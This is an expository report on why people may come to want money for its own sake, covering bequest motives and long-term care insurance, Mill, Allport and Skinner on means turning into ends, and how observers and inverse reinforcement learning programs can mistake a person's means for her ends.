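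Ameriks and Caplin later worked with Briggs and others on *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (2020), which used similar questions and gave more weight to care. They estimated a model in which the value of money depends on a person's health, using strategic questions and wealth data collected in a research project of the investment company Vanguard. They found that the wish to be able to pay for one's own long-term care explains a substantial part of the wealth that older Americans hold, and that people want money for care considerably more than they want to leave it to others. The two studies are compatible, because the wish to leave money can be common and still be weaker than the wish for good care.

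*At Home versus in a Nursing Home*, another study that used strategic questions, found that extra money is worth significantly more to people who receive care at home than to people in a nursing home. Someone who expects to receive care at home therefore has more reason to save.

Answers like these depend on how well people can imagine being very old and ill, and people lose nothing by answering wrongly. Their choices about insurance are a test with real money at stake.

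### The insurance that people don't buy

American insurers sell policies that pay for long-term care. On average, buyers who keep their policies for life get back 82 cents in benefits for each dollar of premium, and the other 18 cents goes to the insurer. If Edith and Joan could buy a policy on those terms, a dollar of premium would bring each of them $3.28 if she needed care, since 82 cents divided by a one-in-four chance is $3.28. It would bring nothing otherwise. The average value of that dollar would be

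$$\text{Edith: } \tfrac14 \times 3.28 \times 8 = 6.56 \qquad \text{Joan: } \tfrac14 \times 3.28 \times 2 = 1.64.$$

A saved dollar is worth 2 to both Edith and Joan. Edith should therefore buy insurance so she can spend more of her savings while she is well, but Joan should turn it down, because the money she saves for care isn't wasted if she stays healthy.

Economists had often taken the opposite view, that people who want to leave money should be keener on insurance, because a long stay in a nursing home can wipe out an inheritance. Lockwood agrees that insurance protects bequests, but he estimates that most retirees don't mind the risk to their bequests enough to pay the insurer's margin, and insured people also lose some help from Medicaid.

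He tested this on 3,386 single American retirees, following their wealth from 1998 to 2008. Like De Nardi and colleagues, he adjusted the preferences of simulated retirees to match the data, but he matched insurance choices as well as wealth. Only 5.6% of the retirees in their seventies in 1998 had long-term care insurance, and even in the wealthiest quarter only 12.5% did.

When Lockwood fitted a model without a bequest motive to all of these data, it predicted that 15.3% would have insurance, including about half of the wealthiest quarter. When he made the same model match median wealth, its prediction for insurance was much worse:

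| Share who own | Observed | Model with a bequest motive | Model without one, fitted to median wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care insurance | 5.6% | 4.3% | 40.1% |
| A life annuity | 7.1% | 6.1% | 33.8% |

A life annuity turns savings into an income that lasts as long as the buyer lives. The second row is a good check on the two models because Lockwood didn't use annuity purchases to fit either one.

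Lockwood simulated a healthy woman of 67 with $200,000 in savings and an income of $20,000 a year. If she doesn't care about leaving bequests but is cautious enough to save as much as real retirees do, she leaves $103,600 on average, over half of what she started with. She would pay up to $97,700 for access to a typical insurance policy, on top of the premiums. If she instead has the bequest motive that Lockwood estimated, someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to take the policy.

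Including insurance changed the estimates because the bequest motive affects insurance differently from saving. Most other possible explanations for retirees' behaviour push the two in the same direction. A person who is more afraid of risk, or who hates the idea of Medicaid care, saves more and also wants more insurance. A person who wrongly believes that Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, will pay for a nursing home buys little insurance and has less reason to save. Of these explanations, only the wish to leave money makes people save more and insure less, the pattern Lockwood found in the data.

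The same data reveal little about retirees' patience or their dislike of risk, because many combinations of the two lead to much the same saving and insurance. His fitted model implied that retirees are unusually impatient. When he replaced this estimate with a more standard one, the estimated bequest motive barely changed, but the estimate of how much retirees dislike risk fell by more than half.

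A comparison between richer and poorer retirees supported the same conclusion. If people save mainly out of fear of medical bills, those in the middle should save the most relative to their means, since the rich can afford the bills and the poor can rely on Medicaid. But retirees in the middle save less than they would if that fear were their only motive. When Lockwood fitted the model without a bequest motive to the rest of the wealth distribution, it overstated median wealth by about $29,600, or 41%.

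People may have other reasons to go without insurance. Insurers turn some applicants down, and Lockwood allowed for this by letting only healthy people buy. Buyers might also worry that the insurer will fail, or that they will stop paying and lose their cover. Lockwood calculated that, without a bequest motive, such worries could explain why so few people who save this much buy a policy only if it had more than a 75% chance of vanishing at about the worst possible time. This makes distrust of insurers an unlikely explanation for most people, but the calculation doesn't cover retirees who have never thought about buying insurance.

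### Where economists still differ

In the newest estimates, more of retirees' choices come from not having thought about them. Michaud and St-Amour (2026), in *Longevity, Health and Housing Risks Management in Retirement*, surveyed Canadian households about annuities, long-term care insurance and reverse mortgages, which are loans that let older owners spend some of their house's value. They fitted a life-cycle model to the choices people said they would make. People had little interest in these products partly because they wanted to leave bequests, strongly disliked risk, cared about the distant future, and found it hard to replace their home with anything else. Michaud and St-Amour attribute the rest to inertia and gaps in people's knowledge of the products. If inertia keeps many retirees from buying insurance, Joan's lack of insurance is weaker evidence that she wants to leave money to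 her son.

Economists also disagree about how much people value money for a time when they are ill or disabled. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues found that people strongly want money for when they need care, while Michaud and St-Amour found that people expect to get much less out of money once disabled. The two studies asked different questions in different countries, and Canada's public insurance may explain some of the difference. If people want less money for their own care, more of their saving must be explained by other motives, such as the wish to leave a bequest.

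Economists have not agreed on the strength of the bequest motive either. Lockwood estimates that people start to leave money once they can spend about $17,100 a year on themselves, less than half the level that De Nardi and colleagues estimated. He considers his estimate stronger than theirs and weaker than that of Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, but others have ranked an earlier version of it above both. He warns that such rankings are often ambiguous, because under one estimate people can start leaving money at a lower level of wealth than under another, yet leave a smaller share of each further dollar.

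Even a strong wish to leave an inheritance may explain only a small part of the money people leave. In Lockwood's model, a 67-year-old woman with the estimated bequest motive and no insurance leaves $51,600 on average. Without the motive, and with nothing else changed, she still leaves $40,400. This fits the claim by Dynan and colleagues that most inheritances would exist even if people had no wish to leave them. However, Lockwood finds that the motive makes retirees as a whole spend their wealth considerably more slowly.

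*Long Term Care Insurance, Annuities, and the Under-Insurance*, a study that used strategic survey questions, found that people who have already given money to their families want especially little long-term care insurance and few annuities compared with what a standard model predicts for them. The model already includes a bequest motive, but its account of what parents want for their children is evidently missing something, perhaps the wish to help them now or an expectation that the children will help in return.

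Liking wealth is even harder to distinguish from wanting to leave it to others. In Lockwood's and De Nardi's models, a person can value only what they consume and what they leave. A retiree who enjoyed being rich and never thought about heirs might also save a lot and buy no insurance, and in these models they would appear to have a bequest motive. Someone who has both an annuity and care insurance, yet neither spends much nor gives much away, is more likely to like wealth itself, though they might just be waiting to leave it in their will. Economists have few such people to study, because only about one in ten single retirees has care insurance and about one in seventeen has an annuity.

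## When a person comes to want the means for its own sake

Some retired people may keep their savings because they like being wealthy, and a colleague who writes down "money" as Ana's final end could be right too. People do sometimes come to want for its own sake what they once wanted only as a means. Ana's full wallet had a reward of 0 and a value of 10, all of it from the week at the sea that the money would pay for. If she has come to like having money, the wallet might now have a reward of 3 as well:

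$$\text{value} = \underbrace{3}_{\text{having the money}} + \underbrace{10}_{\text{the trip}} = 13$$

Ana's behaviour depends only on the wallet's total value. If that value is 13, 3 of it might be a reward for having the wallet itself, with the rest coming from the holiday it leads to. Or the wallet might have no reward of its own and lead to a better holiday. If money could never buy anything again, the wallet's value would fall to 3 in the first case and to 0 in the second.

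### Mill and the heap of pebbles

John Stuart Mill had to explain the love of money in *Utilitarianism* (1863) because it threatened his moral theory. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and his evidence that it is desirable was that people desire it. This argument works only if people desire nothing else for its own sake, and Mill knew that they seem to desire other things in this way. He wrote that money is in itself no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, since its worth lies entirely in what it will buy. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to use it, he added, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

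Mill explained the love of money by association. People connect money so often with the things it brings that having it comes to please them directly. He thought the same happens with power and fame, although these also seem to give some pleasure from the start. Most of their attraction, he believed, comes from the "immense aid" they give to our other wishes. He concluded that money has become a part of happiness for someone who loves it. Such a person is happy just to have it, or expects to be, and is unhappy without it. Mill also thought that people come to love virtue in this way, and that life would be poor if they couldn't come to enjoy things that first left them indifferent.

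In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore dismissed Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness as contemptible nonsense. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be part of somebody's pleasant feelings. If they were, he argued, a cab-horse might as well be St Paul's Cathedral. He accused Mill of saying that money is desirable only as a means, admitting that people desire it for itself, and then covering the contradiction by calling the means part of the end. Moore thought Mill had made this mistake by failing to distinguish what people desire from what is desirable.

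Moore is right to reject Mill's argument for hedonism. Suppose Ana has come to love her savings. If she wants the savings for their own sake, she wants something other than pleasure, and Mill's claim that people want only happiness is false. If she wants the warm feeling she gets from looking at her balance, the money is still a means to that feeling. Mill leans towards the second answer when he says that people who love virtue do so because they take pleasure in being aware of it. He could avoid this problem by using "happiness" more broadly, to mean a whole life with many parts, much as dancing is part of a party and not a means to it. But then his claim that people want only happiness would mean little more than that people want what they want.

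These objections don't refute Mill's psychological observation that some people want money for itself. Moore's charge of contradiction relies on that observation. The confusion between the desired and the desirable doesn't affect it either, since the observation concerns only what people desire.

Almost any record of Ana's behaviour would look the same whether she wanted money or the feeling of having it. An unusual choice could distinguish the two. Suppose she can have either £40,000 that she may never spend or give away, or an error on her bank's website that shows £40,000 she doesn't have. She will forget making the choice and never discover the error. If she cares only about the feeling, she has no reason to prefer the real money.

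### Motives that outlive their purpose

Mill's account explains how a means can become pleasant, but people also keep up old pursuits that bring little pleasure. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Gordon Allport (1937) offered a broader theory, in which a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. He compared the later motive to a tree that grew from a seed but no longer gets nourishment from it. He was arguing against psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few inborn instincts.

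Allport described a wealthy banker who first went to sea to earn a living and still craves the sea. A miser may learn thrift when he is poor and go on hoarding long after the need has passed. A businessman with plenty of money works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, for the sake of his plans.

Allport presented these anecdotes as common sense before turning to experiments. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Rats trained to take a long, difficult path kept using it for a time even after they had learned a short, easy one. Olson put collodion, a sticky liquid that dries to a film, on rats' ears, which made them scratch and clean themselves. A month after he started, their ears showed no irritation under the microscope, but the rats still scratched and cleaned themselves a great deal. Allport also cited industrial research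 in which workers sped up for a special incentive and kept up the pace after it ended.

All of this shows behaviour outlasting its purpose, but not that anyone has gained a new final end. A rat that takes the long path for a while probably hasn't come to want it for its own sake. Habit would explain the rats' behaviour at least as well, and perhaps the factory workers' too.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a different objection. If practice turns means into ends, people should most want to exercise the skills they have practised most, but hardly anyone walks or gets dressed for the sake of it. Allport thought this a strong point and narrowed his claim. He replied that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it, which is why a learner longs to drive and an experienced driver just uses the car to get somewhere. Interests such as art, science and love last, he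 argued, because nobody ever finishes with them.

The revised theory fits money rather well, because a fortune can always grow, while Ana's brother's debts will be settled with a last payment. But Hobbes's cautious person, who keeps acquiring more to protect what they already have, never finishes either, and still wants money as a means. The revision also makes the theory harder to test, because whenever a means doesn't become an end, a defender can say the person had mastered it.

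### Rewards that go with everything

The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in a 1953 chapter called *Operant Behavior*, gave a reason why people should become attached to money in particular. He defined a reinforcer as any event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon. If a light comes on every time the pigeon gets food, the light becomes a reinforcer too, and an experimenter can use it to train the bird. The light becomes a stronger reinforcer the more often it is paired with food, provided the food follows soon after, and it quickly stops working once the food stops coming.

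Skinner called a reinforcer "generalized" if it has been paired with several basic rewards, so that it works whichever of them the animal currently lacks. A light paired only with food works only when the animal is hungry. Money was his prime example of a generalized reinforcer, because people can exchange it for so many things. It also has a definite form and an obvious exchange value, so people can see exactly which action earned it. He put attention, approval, affection and other people's submission in the same class, and these come close to what this report calls standing. He thought prestige and esteem work as generalized reinforcers only insofar as they guarantee how others will behave.

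Made-up numbers show how much difference the extra rewards make. Suppose a person has $n$ needs, each pressing on any given day with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. A token that serves all of them is attractive on a share of days equal to

$$1-(1-0.3)^n,$$

which is 30% for one need and 83% for five.

So far this theory explains why money is useful, and it would hold even for someone who never came to love money. Skinner also claimed that generalized reinforcers eventually work without the basic rewards that once came with them. For example, people play games of skill for their own sake, and a miser may starve rather than part with his money. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner repeated that money reinforces people even when they don't exchange it for anything.

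Skinner gave no experiment for the miser, and the case fits poorly with the pigeon's light, which soon lost its power without food. He could reply that money almost never loses its backing completely, since it would have to stop buying everything at once. He also reported that behaviour lasts much longer after rewards stop if they used to come only occasionally. Under some reward schedules, a pigeon makes as many as 10,000 responses before it more or less gives up. A man who hoarded for forty years and only sometimes benefited could therefore go on hoarding for years because of those old benefits. An observer who met him during those years could easily conclude that he wants money for itself.

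### When the activity and the goal become one

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) use the term "means-ends fusion" for a means turning into an end. In *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, they argue that a person is intrinsically motivated to the degree that an activity and its goal seem to the person to be one thing. They propose that fusion is more likely when the activity and goal have often occurred together, are uniquely linked and are similar, and when the activity achieves the goal immediately.

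Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, give the example of a stroll in the park. If asked why they were strolling, most people could only say that they wanted to. Someone who crosses the same park to get to work has a purpose separate from the walk, and checks the time.

Under this theory, people can be intrinsically motivated in activities they seem to do only for money. Fishbach and Woolley describe an employee excited by an approaching bonus and a gambler for whom winning money is part of the thrill of pulling the lever. They also report a study by Melnikoff and colleagues in which people found a simple tile-clicking game more absorbing when clicking was more strongly linked to winning a bonus.

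Ana's shift leads to pay, and the pay leads to the flat. The gambler's fusion is in the first of these two links. He loves trying to win, but he may still want the winnings only for what they buy. Ana might likewise find a shift exciting because it is well paid, while money remains a means to her. For money to become a final end, the fusion has to be in the second link, so that having money and having what it brings feel like the same thing.

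The theory gives mixed predictions for the second link, between money and what it buys. Money and the things it buys go together constantly, which favours fusion. But a banknote doesn't much resemble a flat, and years can pass between starting work and buying the flat. Money meets the uniqueness condition least well, because money serves nearly every end.

### Do many uses help or hinder?

Fishbach and Woolley argue that an extra goal can weaken the link between an activity and the goal it already serves, which they call dilution. In the best-known experiment, by Lepper, Greene and Nisbett in 1973, children who liked drawing received a "Good Player Award" with a gold star and a ribbon. Once the awards stopped, the children drew much less than before, apparently because the prize had changed why they drew.

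Food gives a cleaner example, since the extra goal is not taken away. Children aged three to five ate less of a snack of carrots or crackers after hearing that the snack would help them read or count. In a study of college students, participants ate almost 30% less when a label stressed the health benefits of turnips than when it made them sound tasty. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect, that people judge a means to be less effective for each goal when they learn that it serves more goals.

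If dilution applies to money, Mill had things the wrong way round. He thought that the love of power and fame becomes so intense because they help with all our wishes. Skinner also relied on the number of rewards. The theories compare as follows:

| Account | What turns a means into an end | What this implies for money |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | Association with what it brings | Likely, since money brings so many things |
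| Allport | Pursuing something that is never finished | Likely if the person has no fixed target |
| Skinner | Pairing with many different rewards | Very likely |
| Means-ends fusion | Frequent pairing, a unique link, similarity and quick results | Unclear, since money has many uses |

Part of the conflict between the theories disappears if money can attract people steadily, as Skinner thought, while being only weakly linked to each end it serves, as dilution suggests. Suppose one token serves a single need and another serves five, and dilution makes each of the second token's five links a fifth as strong as the first token's one link. In the example where each need is pressing on 30% of days, the two tokens have the same average pull, because the five weak links add up to one strong one. But the five-purpose token has some pull on 83% of days, compared with 30% for the one-purpose token.

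Experiments with pigeons give the claim about steadiness a little support. In one, pigeons could earn three kinds of token, exchangeable for food, for water, or for either, and their choices suggested that the third kind could substitute for the other two. Few earlier studies had compared single-purpose and general tokens directly, because nearly all work on animals used single-purpose tokens, while most work on people used something more like money. The pigeons could still exchange their tokens, so the result doesn't show whether a bird would go on wanting tokens it couldn't spend.

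The evidence on what happens when a reward ends is also mixed. Allport's factory workers kept up their pace, whereas Lepper's children lost interest in drawing. Fishbach and Woolley explain the difference by expectations. Workers expect to be paid, so pay doesn't change what they think the job is for, but a child doesn't expect a prize for drawing. They also cite Goswami and Urminsky, who found that when bonuses do reduce effort, the reduction is brief. Their explanation seems reasonable, and it means that Ana's pay is unlikely to have spoiled any pleasure she takes in nursing.

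Adding a goal sometimes does harm and sometimes helps. West Point cadets who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate than those who wanted only to develop themselves. Yet firefighters who both enjoyed their work and wanted to help people signed up for more overtime than those with just one of these motives. Fishbach and Woolley say that too many goals dilute an activity and too few leave it without enough justification. They may well be right, but because their theory allows an added goal to have either effect, it doesn't predict which effect money's many uses will have.

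Comparing savings for a specific goal with general savings would be a better test. Ana might put £200 a month into an account for the flat, while a second nurse puts the same sum into an account for whatever comes up. If uniqueness matters most, Ana should become more attached to her balance than the second nurse. Mill and Skinner would expect the opposite. Researchers would then have to make the balances useless, for example by giving each nurse what she was saving for, and see who minded spending or losing the money.

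### Taking away the usefulness

Economists and consumer psychologists have come closer to such a test by keeping people's final rewards the same and changing only the tokens they earn along the way. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) studied a "medium", meaning points or money that people receive for their effort and can then trade for something they want, but which has no value in itself. If people cared only about the outcome, adding a medium would not change their choices.

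In one experiment by Hsee and colleagues, described in AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, a group of students chose between working six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and working seven minutes for a different reward. The researchers looked at what changed when points came between the work and the reward. They concluded that a medium such as points can change which option people choose, and they identified three illusions behind this effect.

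Suppose Ana's hospital pays for some shifts in stamps, and any stamps left over are worthless.

The first illusion is one of advantage. A short shift earns 50 stamps, which buy a pizza, and a longer one earns 80, which buy a curry. Ana slightly prefers pizza, so she would take the short shift if the hospital paid her directly in meals. But she may take the longer one because 80 stamps look like better pay than 50.

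The second is an illusion of certainty. If a draw at the end of the month decides whether 80 stamps buy a weekend away or a mug, the reward for a long shift is a gamble. But it feels certain to Ana because she receives exactly 80 stamps every time.

The third is an illusion of steady returns. Suppose a nurse can exchange the stamps from $n$ shifts for a holiday worth $10\sqrt{n}$ to her, and the tiredness from each shift takes away 3. The first shift adds 10, the second 4.1, the third 3.2 and the fourth 2.7, so she should stop after three. But the fourth shift earns as many stamps as the first, so if she is watching her stamps pile up, she has no obvious reason to stop.

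Ordinary money has a similar effect. Spiller and Ariely (2020) summarise earlier research in which people responded to the nominal size of prices and wages even when the money's buying power stayed the same. If Ana's hourly wage rises from £20 to £21 while all prices rise by 5%, an hour's work buys the same amount as before, but she may well feel better paid.

These results are good evidence that people sometimes pursue tokens beyond their usefulness, but weaker evidence that people want tokens for their own sake. Each illusion makes an option look as though it will bring more of what the person wants. If someone showed Ana the sums, she might well take the pizza and stop after three shifts, whereas a person who wanted stamps for their own sake would carry on. To distinguish the two, an experiment needs to add the tokens, then explain the trick and offer the choice again.

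The test can be adapted to other common means. For information, the experimenter must make sure that the answer can't change any decision. While Ana was choosing a flat, a survey that identified the dry one was worth up to 4 to her. If she has bought the dry flat and would still pay to find out what was wrong with the other, she is either curious or planning to use the answer in a way the experimenter hasn't thought of. A nurse who likes to decide things for herself would give up something to choose her own rota even if her manager would have chosen the same one. Skinner wrote of people who control "for the sake of control", and this choice would identify them.

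A test of whether someone wants standing for its own sake must use admirers who can't help her. Strangers who don't know Ana's name and will never meet her again can't get her a better shift or a reference. If she would still pay for their applause, Skinner's view that esteem matters only through what others will do has to appeal to habit to explain why. After a lifetime in which admiration was useful, she might enjoy it even when it is useless.

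Time is the hardest of the four to test. An experimenter can leave someone with money they can't spend, but can hardly leave them with an hour they can't use, since resting and daydreaming are also uses. A useless hour would be something like a wait in an empty corridor, which few people would pay for. Someone who guards their free time probably wants rest or freedom from orders, and free time is a means to both.

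### Habit, hidden uses and wants a person disowns

A person who keeps seeking a means after it has lost its known uses may be acting from habit rather than wanting it for its own sake. Mill himself insisted that will grows out of desire but can become independent of it, so that people go on doing from habit what they no longer want, and sometimes what they would not choose if they thought about it.

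A change of routine might show whether Ana takes extra shifts out of habit or because she loves money. Suppose she moves to a hospital that offers extra shifts only to nurses who ask. If she loves money she would ask, but a mere habit of saying yes wouldn't prompt her to.

It is harder to rule out that the money still serves some hidden purpose. A retired man who goes without a hearing aid although he has £200,000 in the bank looks like a miser, but he may fear a long illness, or enjoy the respect of nephews who expect to inherit. Suppose that one in twenty savers like him loves money for itself, and that 20% of those people would refuse to buy the hearing aid, against 4% of the rest. His refusal is then five times as likely if he loves money for itself as if he doesn't, which makes it far better evidence than any of Ana's shifts. Even so, the probability that he loves money for itself rises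 only from 5% to about 21%, so some other explanation is still much more likely.

Skinner's starving miser is a stronger case, because almost every end that money serves requires its owner to stay alive. Fear of poverty can't justify starving today, though it could still be his mistaken reason if he is deluded about how much he has or how ill he is.

People can also have wants they would rather not have. Allport counted phobias, nervous tics and an alcoholic's cravings as functionally autonomous, alongside a craftsman's pride in good work, because all of them persist after whatever started them has gone. But the craftsman would be sorry to lose his pride, while the alcoholic in Allport's example describes his craving as a recurring illness. If Ana hates taking shifts but can't stop, she seeks money compulsively, but it isn't one of her final ends. This difference doesn't matter for predicting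 which shifts she will take.

The colleague could ask Ana what she is working for, but her answer might not settle it. Fishbach and Woolley found that online workers promised a bonus for their next task expected to enjoy it less than other workers did, but then enjoyed it more. If people can be wrong about what they will enjoy in the next few minutes, they can also be wrong about what they are working for. Skinner, who didn't believe that purposes explain behaviour, described a man who says he is walking down the street to post a letter. The man does post it, but he takes that walk mainly because he has met someone important to him there before. Ana may sincerely tell the colleague that she works to help her brother pay his debts, and still take every shift in the year after he has paid them off.

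## How an observer comes to mistake a means for an end

Some people come to want money for itself, but if Ana wants it only for what it buys, a colleague who records it as her final end has mistaken a means for an end. The colleague can make this mistake even when reasoning carefully from accurate records. The records may stop before she spends the money. The assumption that she wants money for itself may predict what she does in an ordinary week better than her real end does. The colleague may also never have thought of her real end, or may misjudge how far ahead she plans.

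### Records that stop before the spending

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. If the records end on day 99, they will contain no evidence against that assumption.

A program that includes the goal also gets day 100 right, so it should win by 100 to 99. But a small error can reverse this lead. If the program has the right goal but wrongly predicts that the person will rest on two of the days, it scores 98. Anyone who chose between the programs by score would then keep the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

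Most short observations miss the ending. Someone who watches five days in a row, starting at random within the hundred, has a 1 in 96 chance of seeing the last day. Steinhardt and Evans expect learning programs to have mostly this kind of data, short snapshots of many different people, because people are rarely followed closely for years. They compare the problem to opinion polls, where a 2-point rise in a candidate's support after a speech could mean that 2% of voters switched to her, or that 6% did while 4% left. If half the nurses on Ana's ward take extra shifts in a given week, that week's rota would look the same whether half of them always want more money or every nurse saves for six months and spends for the next six.

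Long records can have the same gap. Internet companies follow individuals for years, but only online. Steinhardt and Evans note that these records may show a student reading course notes and Wikipedia most days, but are less likely to show the exam, or the internship that good marks led to. The hospital's rota could cover ten years of Ana's work without including anything she bought.

### When the means predicts better than the end

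Seeing some of the spending helps, but may not be enough. Suppose the colleague compares two accounts of Ana: she wants money for itself, or she is saving for her children's education. The colleague thinks that someone who wants money for itself would accept a given shift with a probability of 95%. For the parent the colleague's figure is 80%, because a parent would sometimes stay at home with a sick child. If Ana accepts twenty shifts in a row, the evidence favours money by

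$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.80}\right)^{20} \approx 31 \text{ to } 1.$$

Then Ana pays a year's tuition at a private school. The colleague thinks the chance of this was 90% if she was saving for it and 1% if she wanted money for itself. The payment therefore favours education by 90 to 1, and the combined odds are now nearly 3 to 1 for education.

One payment can outweigh twenty shifts, but shifts come round much more often than school fees. The table starts from even odds and assumes that Ana accepts every shift:

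| What the colleague has seen | Odds |
|---|---|
| 20 shifts | 31 to 1 for money |
| 20 shifts and one tuition payment | 2.9 to 1 for education |
| 27 shifts and one tuition payment | 1.2 to 1 for money |
| 52 shifts and one tuition payment | 84 to 1 for money |

After a year of weekly shifts, the colleague would be almost certain that Ana wants money for its own sake, even after seeing her spend it on her children.

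The mistake comes from the colleague's assumption that a parent would accept 80% of shifts. Such a parent would have turned down about ten of the 52, and each refusal would have cancelled the evidence from eight acceptances. The evidence points to money as Ana's final goal only because she accepts more shifts than the colleague expected of a parent. On these figures, if she accepts more than about 89%, the evidence will point to money even if she is saving for school fees. She could easily exceed that if her mother looks after the children on Saturdays.

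Assuming that a person wants money often predicts their behavior better than starting from their real end. To predict from her real end whether Ana will work on a Saturday, the colleague has to guess how a parent fits work around children, and will get some of it wrong. Assuming she wants money avoids these guesses and fits every paid shift, whatever the pay is for.

An observer who only counts correct predictions does even worse. The tuition payment then counts the same as one shift, though its likelihood ratio gives it the weight of 26. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to what a person wants. That is sensible, but to do it the colleague would have to know that school fees matter more than haircuts before knowing what Ana wants.

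An observer can also explain away the revealing event. When the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation finally did her task, the program that allowed only for random mistakes attributed all her choices to a high rate of mistakes, rather than concluding that she had cared about the task all along. Its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly where it had started. Ana's colleague might likewise put the tuition payment down to a moment of guilt.

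### An end that isn't on the list

A model is misspecified when none of the possibilities it allows is true. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem, because the observer rescales the probabilities of those possibilities to add up to 1 even when all of them are false.

Suppose Ana sends her extra pay abroad for her mother's care without the colleague knowing. The colleague considers three ends equally likely: money for itself, travel and a contemplative life. Ana then accepts twenty shifts in a row and stays at home for a year. The colleague thinks someone who wants money for itself accepts 95% of shifts and has a 90% chance of staying at home all year, while for a traveller the figures are 85% and 10%. The colleague soon all but rules out the contemplative life, because someone who wanted it would be extremely unlikely to accept twenty shifts in a row. The colleague ends up about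 99% sure that Ana wants money for itself.

If the list had included paying for a relative's care, with the same starting probability as the others and the same 95% and 90% as money, the probability of money would have ended up just below 50%. Almost half of the colleague's certainty comes from leaving that entry out.

When a person's real final goal is missing from an observer's list of possibilities, money gains more probability than the other entries, because wanting money would explain how someone acts while earning the funds for almost any goal. As the observer rules out more specific goals, money remains. A cautious observer can add an entry for "something else that costs money". Its starting probability would be a guess, but omitting the entry sets that probability to zero.

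The missing entry can also be a fact about the person's abilities. Steinhardt and Evans describe a program that infers someone's goals from their laptop keystrokes. The person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. If the program doesn't account for forgetting, it may infer that the person intends to keep resetting passwords. Human observers wouldn't make this mistake, because they forget passwords too.

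People can also have fewer options than an observer supposes. Steinhardt and Evans warn that an observer who overlooks this may infer that a person strongly prefers not to do something that they actually can't do. Suppose Ana has £40,000 saved but no bank will give her a mortgage. A colleague who thinks she could buy a flat tomorrow will conclude that she would rather have the money than a flat.

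### Misjudging how far ahead she plans

Suppose Ana can spend this month's overtime pay on a weekend away, which is worth 7 to her, or save it towards a flat, which is worth 10 but comes one step later. Saving is worth

$$r_{\text{money}} + \gamma \times r_{\text{flat}},$$

where $r_{\text{money}}$ is any reward she gets from just having the money, $r_{\text{flat}}$ is 10, and $\gamma$ again measures her patience.

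If Ana is patient, with a $\gamma$ of 0.9, saving is worth 9 to her even if she gets no pleasure from having money, so she saves. But suppose the colleague thinks she is impatient, with a $\gamma$ of 0.5. The flat would then be worth only 5 to her now, and she should have taken the weekend away. To explain her saving, the colleague has to suppose that having the money is itself worth more than 2 to her.

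An observer can also make the opposite error and miss that someone values money for itself. If Ana's $\gamma$ is 0.5 and she saves because having money is in itself worth 3 to her, a colleague who assumes her $\gamma$ is 0.9 can explain her saving entirely by her wish for the flat.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny error of this kind leaves no useful guarantee about the result. They illustrate the proof with an agent that can reach a final situation either directly or through a middle one. They add some reward to the step into the middle situation and subtract slightly more from the step out of it. If the two amounts match the agent's patience, its choices stay the same.

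In Ana's case, this means taking the 10 points off the flat and giving 9 points to having the money. If her $\gamma$ is 0.9, saving is worth 9 to her before and after the change, so an observer can't tell from her choice whether she wants the flat or the money. If her $\gamma$ is 0.5, saving is worth 5 before the change and 9 after, and only someone who wants the money would give up the weekend. So two sets of desires that lead to the same choice at one level of patience can lead to opposite choices at another.

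Skalse and Abate measure the error in an inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0 means the inferred function ranks every way of behaving in the same order as the person does, 1 means it ranks them in reverse, and 0.5 means the two rankings are roughly unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's $\gamma$ differs at all from the person's, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. This holds both for people who choose perfectly and for people who follow the softmax rule, in any world where actions make a difference.

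They prove the same for errors about where actions lead. In one example, an agent moves around a grid under either of two reward functions. Both reward it for going right if the floor is slippery, but if it isn't, one rewards going right and the other going left. An observer who is wrong about the floor could infer the opposite of what the agent wants. A wrong value of $\beta$, the number that sets how reliably a person chooses the better option, doesn't cause this problem.

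These theorems describe the worst case, which can be far-fetched. Suppose Ana's $\gamma$ is 0.90 and the colleague assumes 0.89. Moving 10 points from the flat to the money then distorts the value of saving by only 0.1. Distorting it by 10 would require taking 1,000 points off the flat and adding 900 to having the money, and hardly anyone has desires like that. Skalse and Abate grant that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid their result. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they wrote that if the observer's assumptions are nearly right, the inferred rewards will presumably lead to similar choices.

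Small errors in estimating $\gamma$ matter more when the end is far off, because they compound. Suppose the person with the 99 boring days gave up a treat worth 20 on the first day to pursue a goal worth 100. If their $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day, the goal was worth $100 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 37$ then, so giving up the treat made sense. An observer who assumes 0.98 will value the goal at about 14 and conclude that the person must enjoy the boring task. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an error of this size is easy to make.

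*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) tested what happens when a program misjudges how far ahead a person plans. The program inferred the preferences of a person called Alice from the state in which she had left her surroundings, and a robot then acted on them. The robot did worse when the program underestimated how far ahead Alice planned. When the program overestimated this, it still worked out what the robot should avoid doing, but it was worse at inferring her unstated wishes. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have by following only the goal the researchers had given it.

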